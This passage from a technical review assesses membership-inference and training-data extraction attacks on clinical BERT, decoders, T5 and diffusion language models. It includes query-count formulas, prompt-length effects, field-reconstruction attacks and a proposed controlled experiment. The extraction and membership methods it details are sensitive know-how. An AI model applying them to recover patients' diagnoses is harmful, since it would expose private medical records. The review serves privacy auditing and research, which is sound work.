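Some of the rise from 0.900 to 0.960 with inserted names may come from a mismatch between members and non-members. The members had a patient's name in front of each sentence, as in training, but the non-members did not. A model trained on such text learns that sentences start with names, while the PubMed model doesn't. Any sentence with a name in front would then get a score that points more strongly to membership, even if it belonged to a patient whom the model had never trained on. Putting names in front of the non-members' sentences as well would have shown how much of the rise came from this mismatch.

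### How often a flag is right

At a 10% false positive rate, the attack flags 79.2% of members, so it flags members 7.9 times as often as non-members. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of membership by 7.9. If half the candidates are members, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 7.9:1, and about 89% of flagged records are members.

Suppose the attacker tests text from 10,000 patients, of whom 100 were in the training data. The attack flags 79 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 7% of the patients it flags were in the training data.

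| Share of candidates who are members | Flags that are right, 10% false positive rate | Flags that are right, 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 87% |
| 1% | 7% | 38% |

The stricter threshold helps a great deal because a flag then multiplies the odds by 60. But it reaches the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for only in the top row, where the attacker already had a 50% chance of being right.

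Using all of a patient's notes doesn't remove the problem. In that test the attack caught all 99 members, but its reported precision of 93.4% implies that it also flagged seven of the 89 non-members. At those rates, if one in a hundred patients were a member, only about 11% of the patients flagged would be members. The result for short sequences is the more realistic threat, since an attacker who already has the full notes has little left to learn. Jagannatha and colleagues likewise wrote that their attacks could work in practice if the attacker knew a snippet of the patient's record.

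### Where the non-members came from

All these figures depend on a fair comparison between members and non-members. If the two groups contain different kinds of notes, an attack can tell them apart without detecting membership.

Mireshghallah and colleagues describe their non-members in an appendix as 4,072 sequences from 89 MIMIC-III patients whose data the target models had not trained on. The members were the same number of sequences from 99 training patients, redrawn ten times. They don't explain there how the 89 were chosen. In their paper on the target models, Lehman and colleagues mention no patients held back from pretraining. They used four types of note, only from patients whose notes mention them by name, about 60% of those in the database. These patients had 82.6% of the notes, so the remaining patients had shorter records on average. If the 89 came from that remainder, they differed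 from the members before any training.

There is slight evidence that this may have happened. The 89 held-out patients supplied about 46 sequences each, whereas the training text of about 400 million words averaged at least 8,600 words per patient, enough for more than 140 sequences of 60 tokens. The held-out patients may therefore have had unusually short records, although the researchers may have sampled only some of their notes.

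The loss attack also did much better here than in the earlier study. With the average training loss as the threshold, its advantage was about 21 points (calculated from its reported precision and recall). Jagannatha and colleagues found an advantage of no more than 7 points for any attack on any model. Their non-members came from a simple 70–30 split of patients.

One possible explanation is that the models trained for different lengths of time. The target models' developers report about 29 passes through the notes, compared with four in the earlier study. But a version trained for 40 passes was no easier to attack (AUC 0.894). Memorization may have levelled off by then, or the attack may succeed partly for reasons other than memorization.

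The researchers ran a second test with non-members from i2b2, a different collection of medical notes. A random sample of unused MIMIC-III notes ought to be harder to tell from the training notes than text from elsewhere. This held for the loss attack, which had an AUC of 0.662 with MIMIC-III non-members and 0.812 with i2b2. The attack with a reference model did slightly better with MIMIC-III, at 0.900 against 0.881 for i2b2. The gap is small and may mean nothing, but it's not what one would expect from a random sample. On whole patients, loss alone separated the i2b2 patients from the training patients perfectly. Loss is a weak signal, so the perfect score probably means that the model can distinguish its own hospital's style of note.

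Other researchers have since found this fault in many tests of membership attacks on decoders. Developers of new attacks often used text published before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier to separate the two groups by word counts, with no access to the model under attack. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, often better than the published attacks. For a set of Wikipedia passages, the most useful words were years. The classifier scored nearly 1.0 even on a set of old books matched by publication date, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its files. On random splits of training and test data, its AUC fell to about 0.5, and the membership attacks that Meeus and colleagues tried on one such dataset did little better than chance.

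Running the same word-count check on the 89 held-out patients and the 99 training patients would be quick. A score near 0.5 would make the 0.900 much more convincing.

Random assignment avoids the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style decoders, each on a random half of a fixed pool of web text. They ran a strong attack that compares the target model with 128 reference models. For models trained with the usual single pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7. For one model trained for ten passes, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

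This makes a high score against a clinical BERT trained for 29 passes over its data more plausible. Hospitals have far less text than web-scale developers and tend to train on it repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues also point out that the attack on BERT used only one reference model, which makes it less precise. An attacker with more reference models might score above 0.900, while a fairer set of non-members might lower the score. Some of the signal is probably real, since the loss threshold found a little even with a clean split of patients, but the published number makes the size of the leak look more certain than it is.

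### From recognizing a note to recovering it

Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model establishes that the passage was in its training data, but as Cooper and colleagues note in their work on books, an attacker may be able to establish membership even where extraction fails. Membership inference requires candidate texts, as *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out, while extraction requires a long enough opening to prompt the model with.

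Hayes and colleagues tested whether the same texts are vulnerable to both membership inference and extraction. They took the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in one decoder's training data, of which 713 were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the most easily extracted member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once. The model had trained on each text only once, so the result might differ for a model that trained on each text repeatedly.

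The two attacks can also be combined, with extraction producing guesses and membership inference checking them. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much the checking adds. They gave a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder the first 50 tokens of 1,000 passages from its training data, had it write 20 continuations of each, and used membership scores to choose the best one. Choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability recovered the exact original for 50.8% of passages, and the best of ten more elaborate scores recovered 51.0%. About half of the top guesses were therefore wrong, even though the benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract.

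Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to believe the top guess. The best score separated right guesses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.826 for plain probability. A threshold that lets through 5% of the wrong guesses keeps about 41% of the right ones. An attacker who accepts only the guesses that pass would be right about 89% of the time instead of 51%, but would discard most of the genuine text.

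Al Sahili and colleagues also trained two small decoders for three passes on emails containing phone numbers. Given the text before a number, the models produced the exact number in 33.5% and 44.8% of cases where it had appeared in only one training email. The models' probabilities alone separated correct numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC above 0.9. Extraction and membership inference both succeeded in this setup, which is closer to a hospital's situation than web-scale training is.

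These were all decoders, which can generate their own guesses. For a clinical BERT, the reference-model attack may already be able to check guesses, but good guesses are hard to get, as Vakili and Dalianis's generated sentences showed. An attacker might instead write the guesses by hand, scoring "Maria Peeters has HIV" against the same sentence with other diseases. Lehman and colleagues tried something like this using the clinical model alone, and common conditions obscured the signal. Subtracting a reference model's score is an obvious correction to try, but Mireshghallah and colleagues tested only sequences from real notes. They write that membership inference isn't enough for a thorough privacy analysis and that their work would need to extend to attacks that reconstruct the data.

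## Do decoders memorize more than masked models, or only reveal it more readily?

The reference-model attack on clinical BERT suggests that a masked model's weights can hold information about particular notes, although attempts to make BERT write out those notes mostly failed. Decoders do write out training text. Next-token training may make them memorize more of it, or they may memorize no more than other models of their size and only make it easier to extract. This matters to a hospital choosing what to release, because training a masked model instead of a decoder gives patients lasting protection only if masked models memorize less. If they memorize as much, a better attack could remove that protection.

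### How much text comes out of decoders

In the 2020 attack on GPT-2, researchers prompted the model with short strings from the web, then searched Google for what it wrote. They confirmed 600 memorized passages from a 40-gigabyte training set. Because they checked each passage by hand, nobody could tell whether GPT-2 rarely produced training text or produced much more that went unchecked.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) ran much the same attack on nine decoders with public training data. The researchers gave each model five-token prompts from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and used a program to find runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token passages from its training data. The earlier attack had probably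 worked well too, but its measured results were limited by how much output could be checked.

Nasr and colleagues then tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, which at first appeared about 50 times more private than any earlier model. They suspected that chat training was hiding what the model had memorized. They found a prompt that made it abandon its chat style and emit training text 150 times as often, and they recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. The model had already memorized this text, so the first test had measured only how rarely the model produced it in ordinary use.

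Even among plain decoders, a short run can give the wrong idea of which model memorized more. Pythia 1.4B at first emitted more new memorized passages than GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat itself sooner, and much longer runs showed that GPT-Neo 6B had memorized more in total.

Most later work gives the model the opening of a real training passage and checks whether it continues correctly. An attacker could rarely do this, because it requires already having some of the training data, but it gives a better idea of what the weights hold. Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each book they tested, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second 50 tokens from the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from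 Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average can therefore hide complete memorization of one document, which for a hospital might be one patient's file.

Exact matching also undercounts extraction. A decoder that writes "Maria Peeters has HIV and was hospitalized with pneumonia" exposes her as much as one that reproduces the original "was admitted with". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count such close copies too in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact wording or one of two close variants. Estimating such totals by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Their search method finds a guaranteed minimum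 with about as much computation as 20 attempts. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of passages that count as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### How many tries an attacker needs

A chance of 0.1% sounds small, but an attacker can ask again. Let q be the probability that one query produces the passage. A single query fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The attacker who wants at least one success with probability p therefore needs

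1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

which rearranges to

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If q is 0.001 and p is 0.9, this gives log(0.1) / log(0.999), or about 2,300 queries. A 50% chance takes about 700. When q is small, a 90% chance takes roughly 2.3/q queries, so a passage one-tenth as likely takes ten times as many.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure because the usual test queries the model only once and always takes the most likely next token. On one passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, the model's top choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the standard test recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so 14 queries would give an attacker a 90% chance of seeing it.

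On 10,000 training emails from the Enron collection, the standard test extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling would extract 9.04%. Even unlimited sampling would miss some passages because it considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The standard test extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated queries extracted less. Since the choice of test can reverse the ranking of two decoders of similar size, one score each for a decoder and a masked model is weak evidence of which has memorized more.

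The formula assumes that the attacker can recognize the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. That is easy for a credit card number, which the attacker can test, and harder for a diagnosis. Capping queries, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, helps only if the weights stay private.

### Telling memorization from a good guess

With enough queries, a model might produce a passage it never trained on. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al., July 2026) examines this problem. In an extreme case, someone asks a chat model to repeat a training passage word for word, and it does. This doesn't show that the model memorized the passage, because it can copy any text in its prompt. In the paper's test with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 new ones, OLMo 2 32B repeated both kinds equally often.

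The same error can affect serious methods. One published procedure searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a target sentence, and counts success as extraction. It worked on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky about the shots you don't take. Cooper and colleagues got it to work equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The procedure therefore can't show that Llama memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

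Their remedy is to run the same procedure on comparable text that the model has never trained on. With 999 of these control passages and an accepted false positive rate of 1%, a suspected training passage counts as memorized only if it scores above the tenth-highest control. If the controls are comparable, a passage from outside the training data will pass at most 1% of the time. A stricter test needs more controls, since 999 can't support a false positive rate below 0.1%.

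Ordinary predictability explains far fewer successes when the ending is longer. It could account for about a quarter of OLMo 2 32B's apparent successes on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages. With 50 tokens to predict, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages but only one of the 5,000 controls, and that control turned out to overlap with the training data.

The control for books was a later book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher under Llama 3.1 70B than anything in the control book, so the model had memorized them. But the passages an attacker could expect to see within 100,000 queries covered only 12.3% of the book, even if the attacker already had the 50 tokens before each passage. More than four-fifths of the memorized text was out of reach within that limit.

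Even decoders memorize much more than they reveal, and most comparisons between decoders and masked models measure only the text the models output.

### T5 against GPT-Neo

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the main direct comparison. It compares GPT-Neo, a family of decoders, with T5, a family of masked models in which an encoder takes in text with gaps and a decoder writes the missing words. For a 200-token text, GPT-Neo received the first 150 tokens and had to write the last 50. T5 received 170 tokens and had to restore the other 30. A text counted as memorized only if the model got every missing token right.

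Among texts that appeared 100 times in the training data, the 3-billion-parameter T5 memorized 3.5%. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo memorized 53.6%, about fifteen times as many. The models are close in size, but a lot else differed:

- T5 trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and GPT-Neo on the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, code and other sources. A text that appears 100 times in one is not necessarily like a text that appears 100 times in the other.
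- T5 joins a two-way encoder to a decoder, while GPT-Neo is a decoder alone.
- T5's task in training was to restore hidden spans, and GPT-Neo's was to predict the next token.
- T5 had to fill short gaps scattered through the text, while GPT-Neo had to write 50 tokens in a row. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of memorization in multilingual models, puts the average gap in T5's training at about three tokens.
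- Carlini and colleagues tried one random set of gaps per text.

A short gap with words on both sides is easier to guess than a long continuation, which may have raised T5's score, but trying only one set of gaps per text probably lowered it. Carlini and colleagues correctly point out that averaging over 50,000 texts evens out the effect of random gap choice on T5's overall score. But an attacker could try many of the enormous number of possible gaps in a 200-token text. For Maria's note, the attacker would hide only the diagnosis.

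All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates differences. If every token were equally hard, getting all 30 right 3.5% of the time would mean about 89% accuracy per token, and getting all 50 right 53.6% of the time would mean about 98.8%. Real tokens vary a great deal in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but a fifteenfold gap in the share of texts reproduced perfectly could come from a ten-point gap in per-token accuracy.

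T5's measured memorization also did not rise steadily with repetition. Texts that appeared 138 to 158 times were more likely to count as memorized than texts that appeared 159 to 196 times. Carlini and colleagues found that the less repeated group consisted mainly of blank space, so some of what counted as memorized was just easy to predict.

The paper includes a partial control for the training text. Some of the same researchers had already trained a 1.5-billion-parameter decoder on C4, T5's own corpus. That decoder completed 3.6% of texts that appeared fewer than 35 times, while T5, with twice as many parameters, completed 3.5% of texts with 100 copies. This suggests that more text can be extracted from decoders even when the corpus is the same. The comparison doesn't show how much more, because the repeat counts don't match and the two models faced different tests.

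The paper also tested OPT, a family of decoders trained on a deduplicated mixture that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT completed a smaller share of Pile texts than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters, even though both models predict the next token and attend only to earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation had prevented memorization or a slightly different mix of text had changed what the model memorized. Either way, the change in training text outweighed a 500-fold difference in size. Differences in training text could also explain part of the gap between T5 and GPT-Neo.

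### One dataset, two training tasks

Jagannatha and colleagues trained GPT-2 and BERT on the same hospital notes. GPT-2, the decoder, leaked somewhat more, but they tested only membership, meaning whether someone could tell that a text was in the training data. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained decoders and masked models on the same data, at sizes from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They used WikiText-103, which has only 103 million tokens, so the models could go through it many times, and the 39-billion-token corpus used to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

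Their measure of memorization is the share of training tokens that the model's top guess gets right:

M = tokens guessed correctly / tokens tested

The model gets the true surrounding text each time, so one mistake doesn't affect the next guess. On WikiText-103, larger decoders needed fewer passes over the training text to reach any score between 40% and 95%. Among masked models, the smaller ones learned faster at first, but the larger ones overtook them at scores between 60% and 70% and reached the highest scores sooner. With both training tasks, larger models also scored higher on the training text before their predictions on unseen text started to get worse (overfitting).

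Masked models can therefore memorize a large share of their training text even though training hides random words from them, and larger models tend to memorize more.

M is less useful for judging how much of a model's score comes from memorization. Tirumala and colleagues acknowledge that M can also be seen as accuracy, ignores the model's confidence, and doesn't correct for repeated text. A model scores a point for guessing "pressure" after "high blood" whether or not it trained on that sentence. When a decoder scores 95% on encyclopedia text, memorization must explain a good part of the score, since no model predicts unseen articles that well, but at 40% it may explain very little. Testing the same models on unseen articles would have shown how much to subtract from the score at each stage.

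M is also a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of model. A masked model can use the words on both sides of a gap, which makes its predictions easier. But it predicts only 15% of the tokens in each pass, while a decoder predicts all of them, so it gets less training per pass. The training schedules also differed. On WikiText-103, the learning rate declined over 300 billion tokens for masked models and 100 billion for decoders.

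A high M also doesn't mean that a model will reproduce whole passages. In a decoder that predicted most tokens correctly, the average unbroken run of correct tokens was far shorter than the training texts, which averaged 430 tokens.

They also ran experiments, only on decoders, that are relevant to private records. Names and numbers were among the first things the models memorized, well before verbs and adjectives. Putting a unique document number in front of every text also sped up memorization. Hospital notes tend to begin with a similar identifier, a name or patient number, and removing it may take away a label that helps the model tell one patient's text from another's. When the researchers inserted a batch of new text into training once, the models forgot much of it but never all, and larger models retained more. Whether masked models behave the same way is an open question.

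### One training task, two kinds of network

*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes the network while keeping the task and outputs the same. It compares image classifiers built as convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image through small sliding windows, with classifiers built as transformers, which use attention to let one part of the input draw directly on distant parts. The researchers paired networks of similar size, trained each pair with the same recipe, and made sure every network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly.

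The table shows how well their strongest membership attack worked on the smaller pair of models, ResNet-50 (a CNN with 23.5 million parameters) and Swin-T (a Transformer with 27.5 million). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUC | 0.645 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10, members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.2% | 3.7% |
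| CIFAR-100, AUC | 0.943 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100, members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | 23.8% | 28.5% |

The Transformer leaked more than the CNN in every comparison. In the larger pair, the attack identified 31.0% of the Transformer's training examples on CIFAR-100 and 21.3% of the CNN's. Architecture can therefore change leakage even when the training task is the same.

The reason is less clear. Zhang and colleagues name attention as one of the main causes, along with smaller design choices such as having fewer activation layers, the layers that make a network's calculations non-linear. They also tested ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that copies many features of Transformers but not attention. A simpler membership attack was right 74.7% of the time on ConvNeXt-T, compared with 69.0% on Swin-T and 63.9% on ResNet-50, which suggests that the smaller design choices matter at least as much as attention.

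The dataset mattered more than the network. For ResNet-50, moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 raised the share of members identified from 3.2% to 23.8%, while changing the network on CIFAR-100 made a difference of about five points. Overfitting is the likely reason. With 100 classes and few examples of each, ResNet-50 classified only 56% of new images correctly, compared with 87% on CIFAR-10, though it fit nearly all its training images in both cases.

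Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer a person's race from the vector a network produced for a photograph of their face. They succeeded 73.7% of the time with the larger Transformer and 62.9% with the larger CNN. That result concerns what a network extracts from an input photograph, which may be unrelated to what it memorized in training.

None of this directly answers the question about text models. BERT and GPT are both Transformers with attention. The structural difference is that GPT's attention covers only earlier text, and Zhang and colleagues didn't vary that.

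### Size, repetition, context and training passes

The size of any effect of architecture is easier to judge next to the effects of other factors. Carlini and colleagues measured several of these in decoders, using the same pass-or-fail test. Each row of the table uses its own set of texts, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| What differed | Comparison | Texts completed exactly |
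|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | GPT-Neo 6B with 50 or 450 tokens | 33% or 65% |
| Size of the model | GPT-Neo 125M or 6B, on random texts with 950-token prompts | 4% or 7% |
| Repeated passages in the training data | 1.5B decoder trained on C4 without or with them | 1.2% or 3.6% |
| Whether the model trained on this corpus | GPT-2 or GPT-Neo 1.3B, on texts from GPT-Neo's corpus | 6% or 40% |
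| Objective, network, corpus and test together | T5 3B or GPT-Neo 2.7B | 3.5% or 53.6% |

The size effect looks small in the table because most random texts appear too rarely for any of the models to memorize. On a sample weighted towards repeated texts, making a decoder ten times larger raised the share of texts it completed by 19 percentage points.

The GPT-2 row is the baseline, because GPT-2 trained on different web text. The 6% it completed was mostly number sequences, common phrases and the like. Larger GPT-Neo models completed more, but larger GPT-2 models did not, so the growth with size in GPT-Neo reflects memorization and not only better guessing.

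Prompt length affects how much memorized text a model reveals without changing its weights. Going from 50 to 450 tokens of context doubled the extraction rate. Cooper and colleagues found a larger effect with Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. They could extract about 12.5% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Carlini and colleagues suggest that operators limit prompt length for this reason. An attacker who has only Maria's name and age can't supply a long prompt anyway, but anyone auditing a model before release should use long prompts from the training data, because short ones will miss much of what the model has memorized.

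Decoders of similar size can also differ about as much as a decoder differs from T5. Llama 1 65B, Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B all trained on Books3, which includes *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Counting a passage as extracted when its probability is at least 10%, Cooper and colleagues extracted 75.4% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, 15.0% from Llama 1 65B and 0.1% from Pythia 12B. Pythia is smaller, but the two Llama models are nearly the same size. Meta trained them differently and on different additional text. Copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* elsewhere in the training data may account for some of the gap.

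For a hospital, the number of training passes may matter most. Developers of web-scale models usually go through their data once. The clinical BERT that Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked made about 29 passes over its notes, so it trained on every sentence about as often as a web model trains on a sentence with 29 copies. Deduplicating the notes wouldn't change that. Hayes and other researchers also found that extra passes made a small decoder much easier to attack. A masked model trained for 29 passes could easily have memorized more than a decoder trained for one.

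### An experiment that would separate the two

Decoders clearly reveal more of their training data than masked models do. The evidence that they also memorize more is suggestive at best, because no study described here changes only the objective while keeping the text, model size and amount of training the same. The paired encoders and decoders of *Seq vs Seq* would be a good starting point for such an experiment, since they share training data and a training recipe.

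1. Take a set of de-identified notes, insert invented names, and split the patients into two halves at random. Continue training the encoder and the decoder on one half only.
2. Give both models the same number of passes. In a second run, give both the same number of tokens to predict. A masked model that hides 15% of the tokens needs nearly seven passes to match one pass of a decoder.
3. Ask both models the same question about each patient, such as which disease belongs in "Maria Peeters has ___ and was admitted with pneumonia."
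4. Ask it again about the patients in the other half, and measure how much better each model does on the half it trained on.
5. Finally, count the queries that an attacker would need to get the same fact out as text.

The third step needs some care, because a decoder normally uses only the words to the left of the blank. But it can score the complete sentence with each candidate disease in place. The probability of disease d, given the words on both sides, is then

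P(d | left, right) = P(left, d, right) / Σ P(left, d′, right)

where the sum runs over all the candidate diseases d′. This puts the decoder on the same footing as the masked model, which predicts the blank directly. The candidates should have the same length in tokens, since a masked model has to be told how many tokens to restore.

A third model would show whether any difference comes from the objective or from the network. Researchers can train a one-way network to restore hidden spans, as the 2022 comparison of model designs did, and compare it with the decoder and the encoder. The fourth combination, a fully two-way network that predicts the next token, makes no sense because that token would already be in the network's input.

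Suppose the encoder and the decoder both perform better on their training patients than on other patients, by the same margin, but only the decoder writes out diagnoses within a realistic number of queries. Then masked models memorize just as much, and the hospital is relying on attackers not finding a better extraction method. If the encoder's margin is much smaller, even with an equal amount of training, then the masked objective itself protects patients, and this protection would remain if the weights were released.

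## Can a model trained to fill in blanks be made to write out its training text?

A masked model can generate text by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens, and developers now build large language models that work this way. It may therefore be possible to extract more training text from masked models than the early attacks on BERT suggested.

### Writing by refilling

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, described a simple way to get sentences out of BERT.

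1. Choose a length, such as 40 tokens, and start with every position hidden.
2. Pick a position at random, hide whatever is there, and ask the model how probable each token is in that position, given all the others.
3. Draw a token from the 100 most probable and put it in.
4. Repeat many times, so that each position gets new tokens as the text around it changes.

Human judges rated the smaller BERT's fluency at an average of 2.65 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for a GPT model of about the same size and 2.37 for the larger BERT. BERT's sentences were more varied than GPT's. So even in 2019, a masked model was nearly as fluent as a comparable decoder.

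Wang and Cho argued that BERT implicitly assigns a probability to every sentence and that refilling draws sentences according to those probabilities. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) corrects the second claim by showing that refilling in random order doesn't draw from that distribution, though refilling in a fixed order does converge to a well-defined one. This makes audits harder, because an auditor mostly has to generate samples and check them for a given passage, whereas with a decoder they can calculate how often it would come out.

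Lehman and colleagues sampled text from clinical BERT with this kind of refilling. This method doesn't steer the model toward any particular patient's note, so any note that appears does so by chance.

### BERT's exercise at every level of difficulty

Diffusion language models also start with every token hidden, but they write more systematically. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model guesses all the hidden tokens at once, keeps a few, and guesses the rest again using the kept tokens as context. Most systems keep the guesses the model is most confident about. Some can also hide a token again and replace it.

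The training is close to BERT's. It hides a random share t of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and penalizes the model for each hidden token that it finds improbable:

loss = average over t of [ (1/t) × Σ −log P(hidden token | visible text) ]

If t is always 15%, this is BERT's objective multiplied by a constant. BERT is rarely trained on texts that are mostly hidden, and it performs poorly on them. In *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, Amador Díaz López (2026) applied diffusion-style decoding to an unmodified BERT on passages from Wikipedia.

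| Share of tokens hidden | Hidden tokens that BERT restored correctly |
|---|---|
| 15% | 61.0% |
| 45% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 24.4% |
| 90% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 1.9% |

With everything hidden, BERT mostly repeated itself. (It had trained on Wikipedia, so some of the correct answers may be memorized.)

The second difference is size. The open-weight LLaDA family of diffusion models ranges from 8 billion to 100 billion parameters, far more than either version of BERT. The third difference, decoding, depends more on the user than on the model, since anyone who has a masked model's weights can choose how to fill its blanks.

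The diffusion model LLaDA has much the same network as BERT. Kuleshov and colleagues describe it as "effectively encoder-only, like BERT", although a table in the same article lists it as "decoder-only". A rule that let hospitals publish encoders but not decoders would therefore be hard to apply to LLaDA. Some diffusion models are less like BERT. Google's Gemma Diffusion replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, and its developers started from the weights of a decoder.

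### Turning a released encoder into a writer

Someone who downloads an ordinary encoder can train it to write. Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) did this in *dLLM* with ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. They trained it with the diffusion objective for ten passes over examples of instructions and responses, without changing its architecture. The larger version beat GPT-2, a weak baseline, on most of their benchmarks. It scored 29.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%.

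Amador Díaz López used ordinary BERT training, with the masks placed over the answers, instead of a diffusion objective. This raised BERT's score on easy science questions from 11.0% to 28.2% and let it write paraphrases and questions about as well as a BERT model that other researchers had trained for diffusion. Neither project tried to extract private text, but both show that users can train an encoder to write better, which undermines the assumption that it cannot write well enough to reveal anything.

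### Does withholding the prediction layer help?

A developer could release a masked model without its last layer, which turns vectors into probabilities for words. The attacks on hidden words described so far need those probabilities. But leaving the layer out of BERT withholds less than 1% of the model, because the layer reuses the table of word vectors with which BERT reads its input, and the released file must include that table.

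A borrowed prediction layer works badly at first. Amador Díaz López took a RoBERTa model that had been retrained for multiple-choice reading questions and no longer had its prediction layer, and attached the original RoBERTa's layer. The combined model answered 0.4% of the science questions correctly by filling in blanks. After the whole model was trained further, it answered 41.8% correctly, close to the 44.2% of a similarly trained RoBERTa that had kept its own layer. The low initial score therefore came at least partly from a bad fit between the layer and the network. The layer that Diera and colleagues reattached to their email classifier probably fitted badly too.

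Training the whole model further could overwrite what it memorized, so an attacker might prefer to freeze the network and train only a new layer on public text. None of these experiments tested that approach on private data.

Another attack does not need the missing layer. Dentan, Paran and Shabou (2024), in *Reconstructing training data from document understanding models*, attacked encoders that read scanned forms and receipts. Most of these models had lost their prediction layer and only labelled words, for example as part of a company name, much as the Antwerp model labels patients' names. The attacker has a training document with one field blanked out, and the labels for that field. For each hidden token, a separate masked model, trained on similar public documents, proposes 128 candidates. The attacker inserts each candidate into the document and measures the target model's error on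 its labelling task, expecting the error to be unusually low for the token from the training document.

In one realistic case, the attack reconstructed 6 of the 40 fields it was most confident about, while guessing with the public model alone got 1 of 40. Across all 112 set-ups, the best result was 4.1% of all fields, compared with 0.77% for public guessing in the same set-up. These are the best results from many attempts, and the attack failed when the public documents were of a different kind. Models trained to restore hidden words were the most vulnerable, so training on labels alone reduced the leak. Withholding the layer makes an attack harder, but the weights still contain whatever the model memorized.

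### Extraction from any gap

A masked model can use context from anywhere in a text, not only its beginning, so *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the usual prefix test. The tester hides any chosen set of tokens in a training text, and the text counts as extractable if the model has at least probability p of restoring every hidden token exactly within n attempts. The prefix test is the special case in which all the hidden tokens come at the end.

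The estimated chance of success in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, each conditional on the text visible when the model filled that token in. Because the order of filling varies, this product is averaged over many random orders. On 200 examples, the estimate closely matched the results of 100,000 actual attempts per example.

The number of steps matters because the model chooses tokens in the same step independently of one another. Suppose two tokens are missing and, given the visible text, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct first token and 0.4 to the correct second one. If it fills both at once, the chance of getting both right is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If it fills in the first one correctly before choosing the second, the probability of the correct second token may rise to 0.9, because the two occurred together in training. The chance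 of getting both right is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and an attacker needs 4 attempts instead of 11 for a 90% chance of getting both right at least once.

Luo and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided that extra correct context never makes the right answer less likely. The proof depends mainly on that assumption, which could fail in a particular case, such as when the newly revealed words also appear in a different training text that continues another way. The proof also keeps the order of filling fixed and only splits steps into smaller ones. Their experiments support the result as a tendency. For 200 sets of hidden tokens that the model already had some chance of restoring, the median success rate rose as they increased the number of steps from one in total to one per token.

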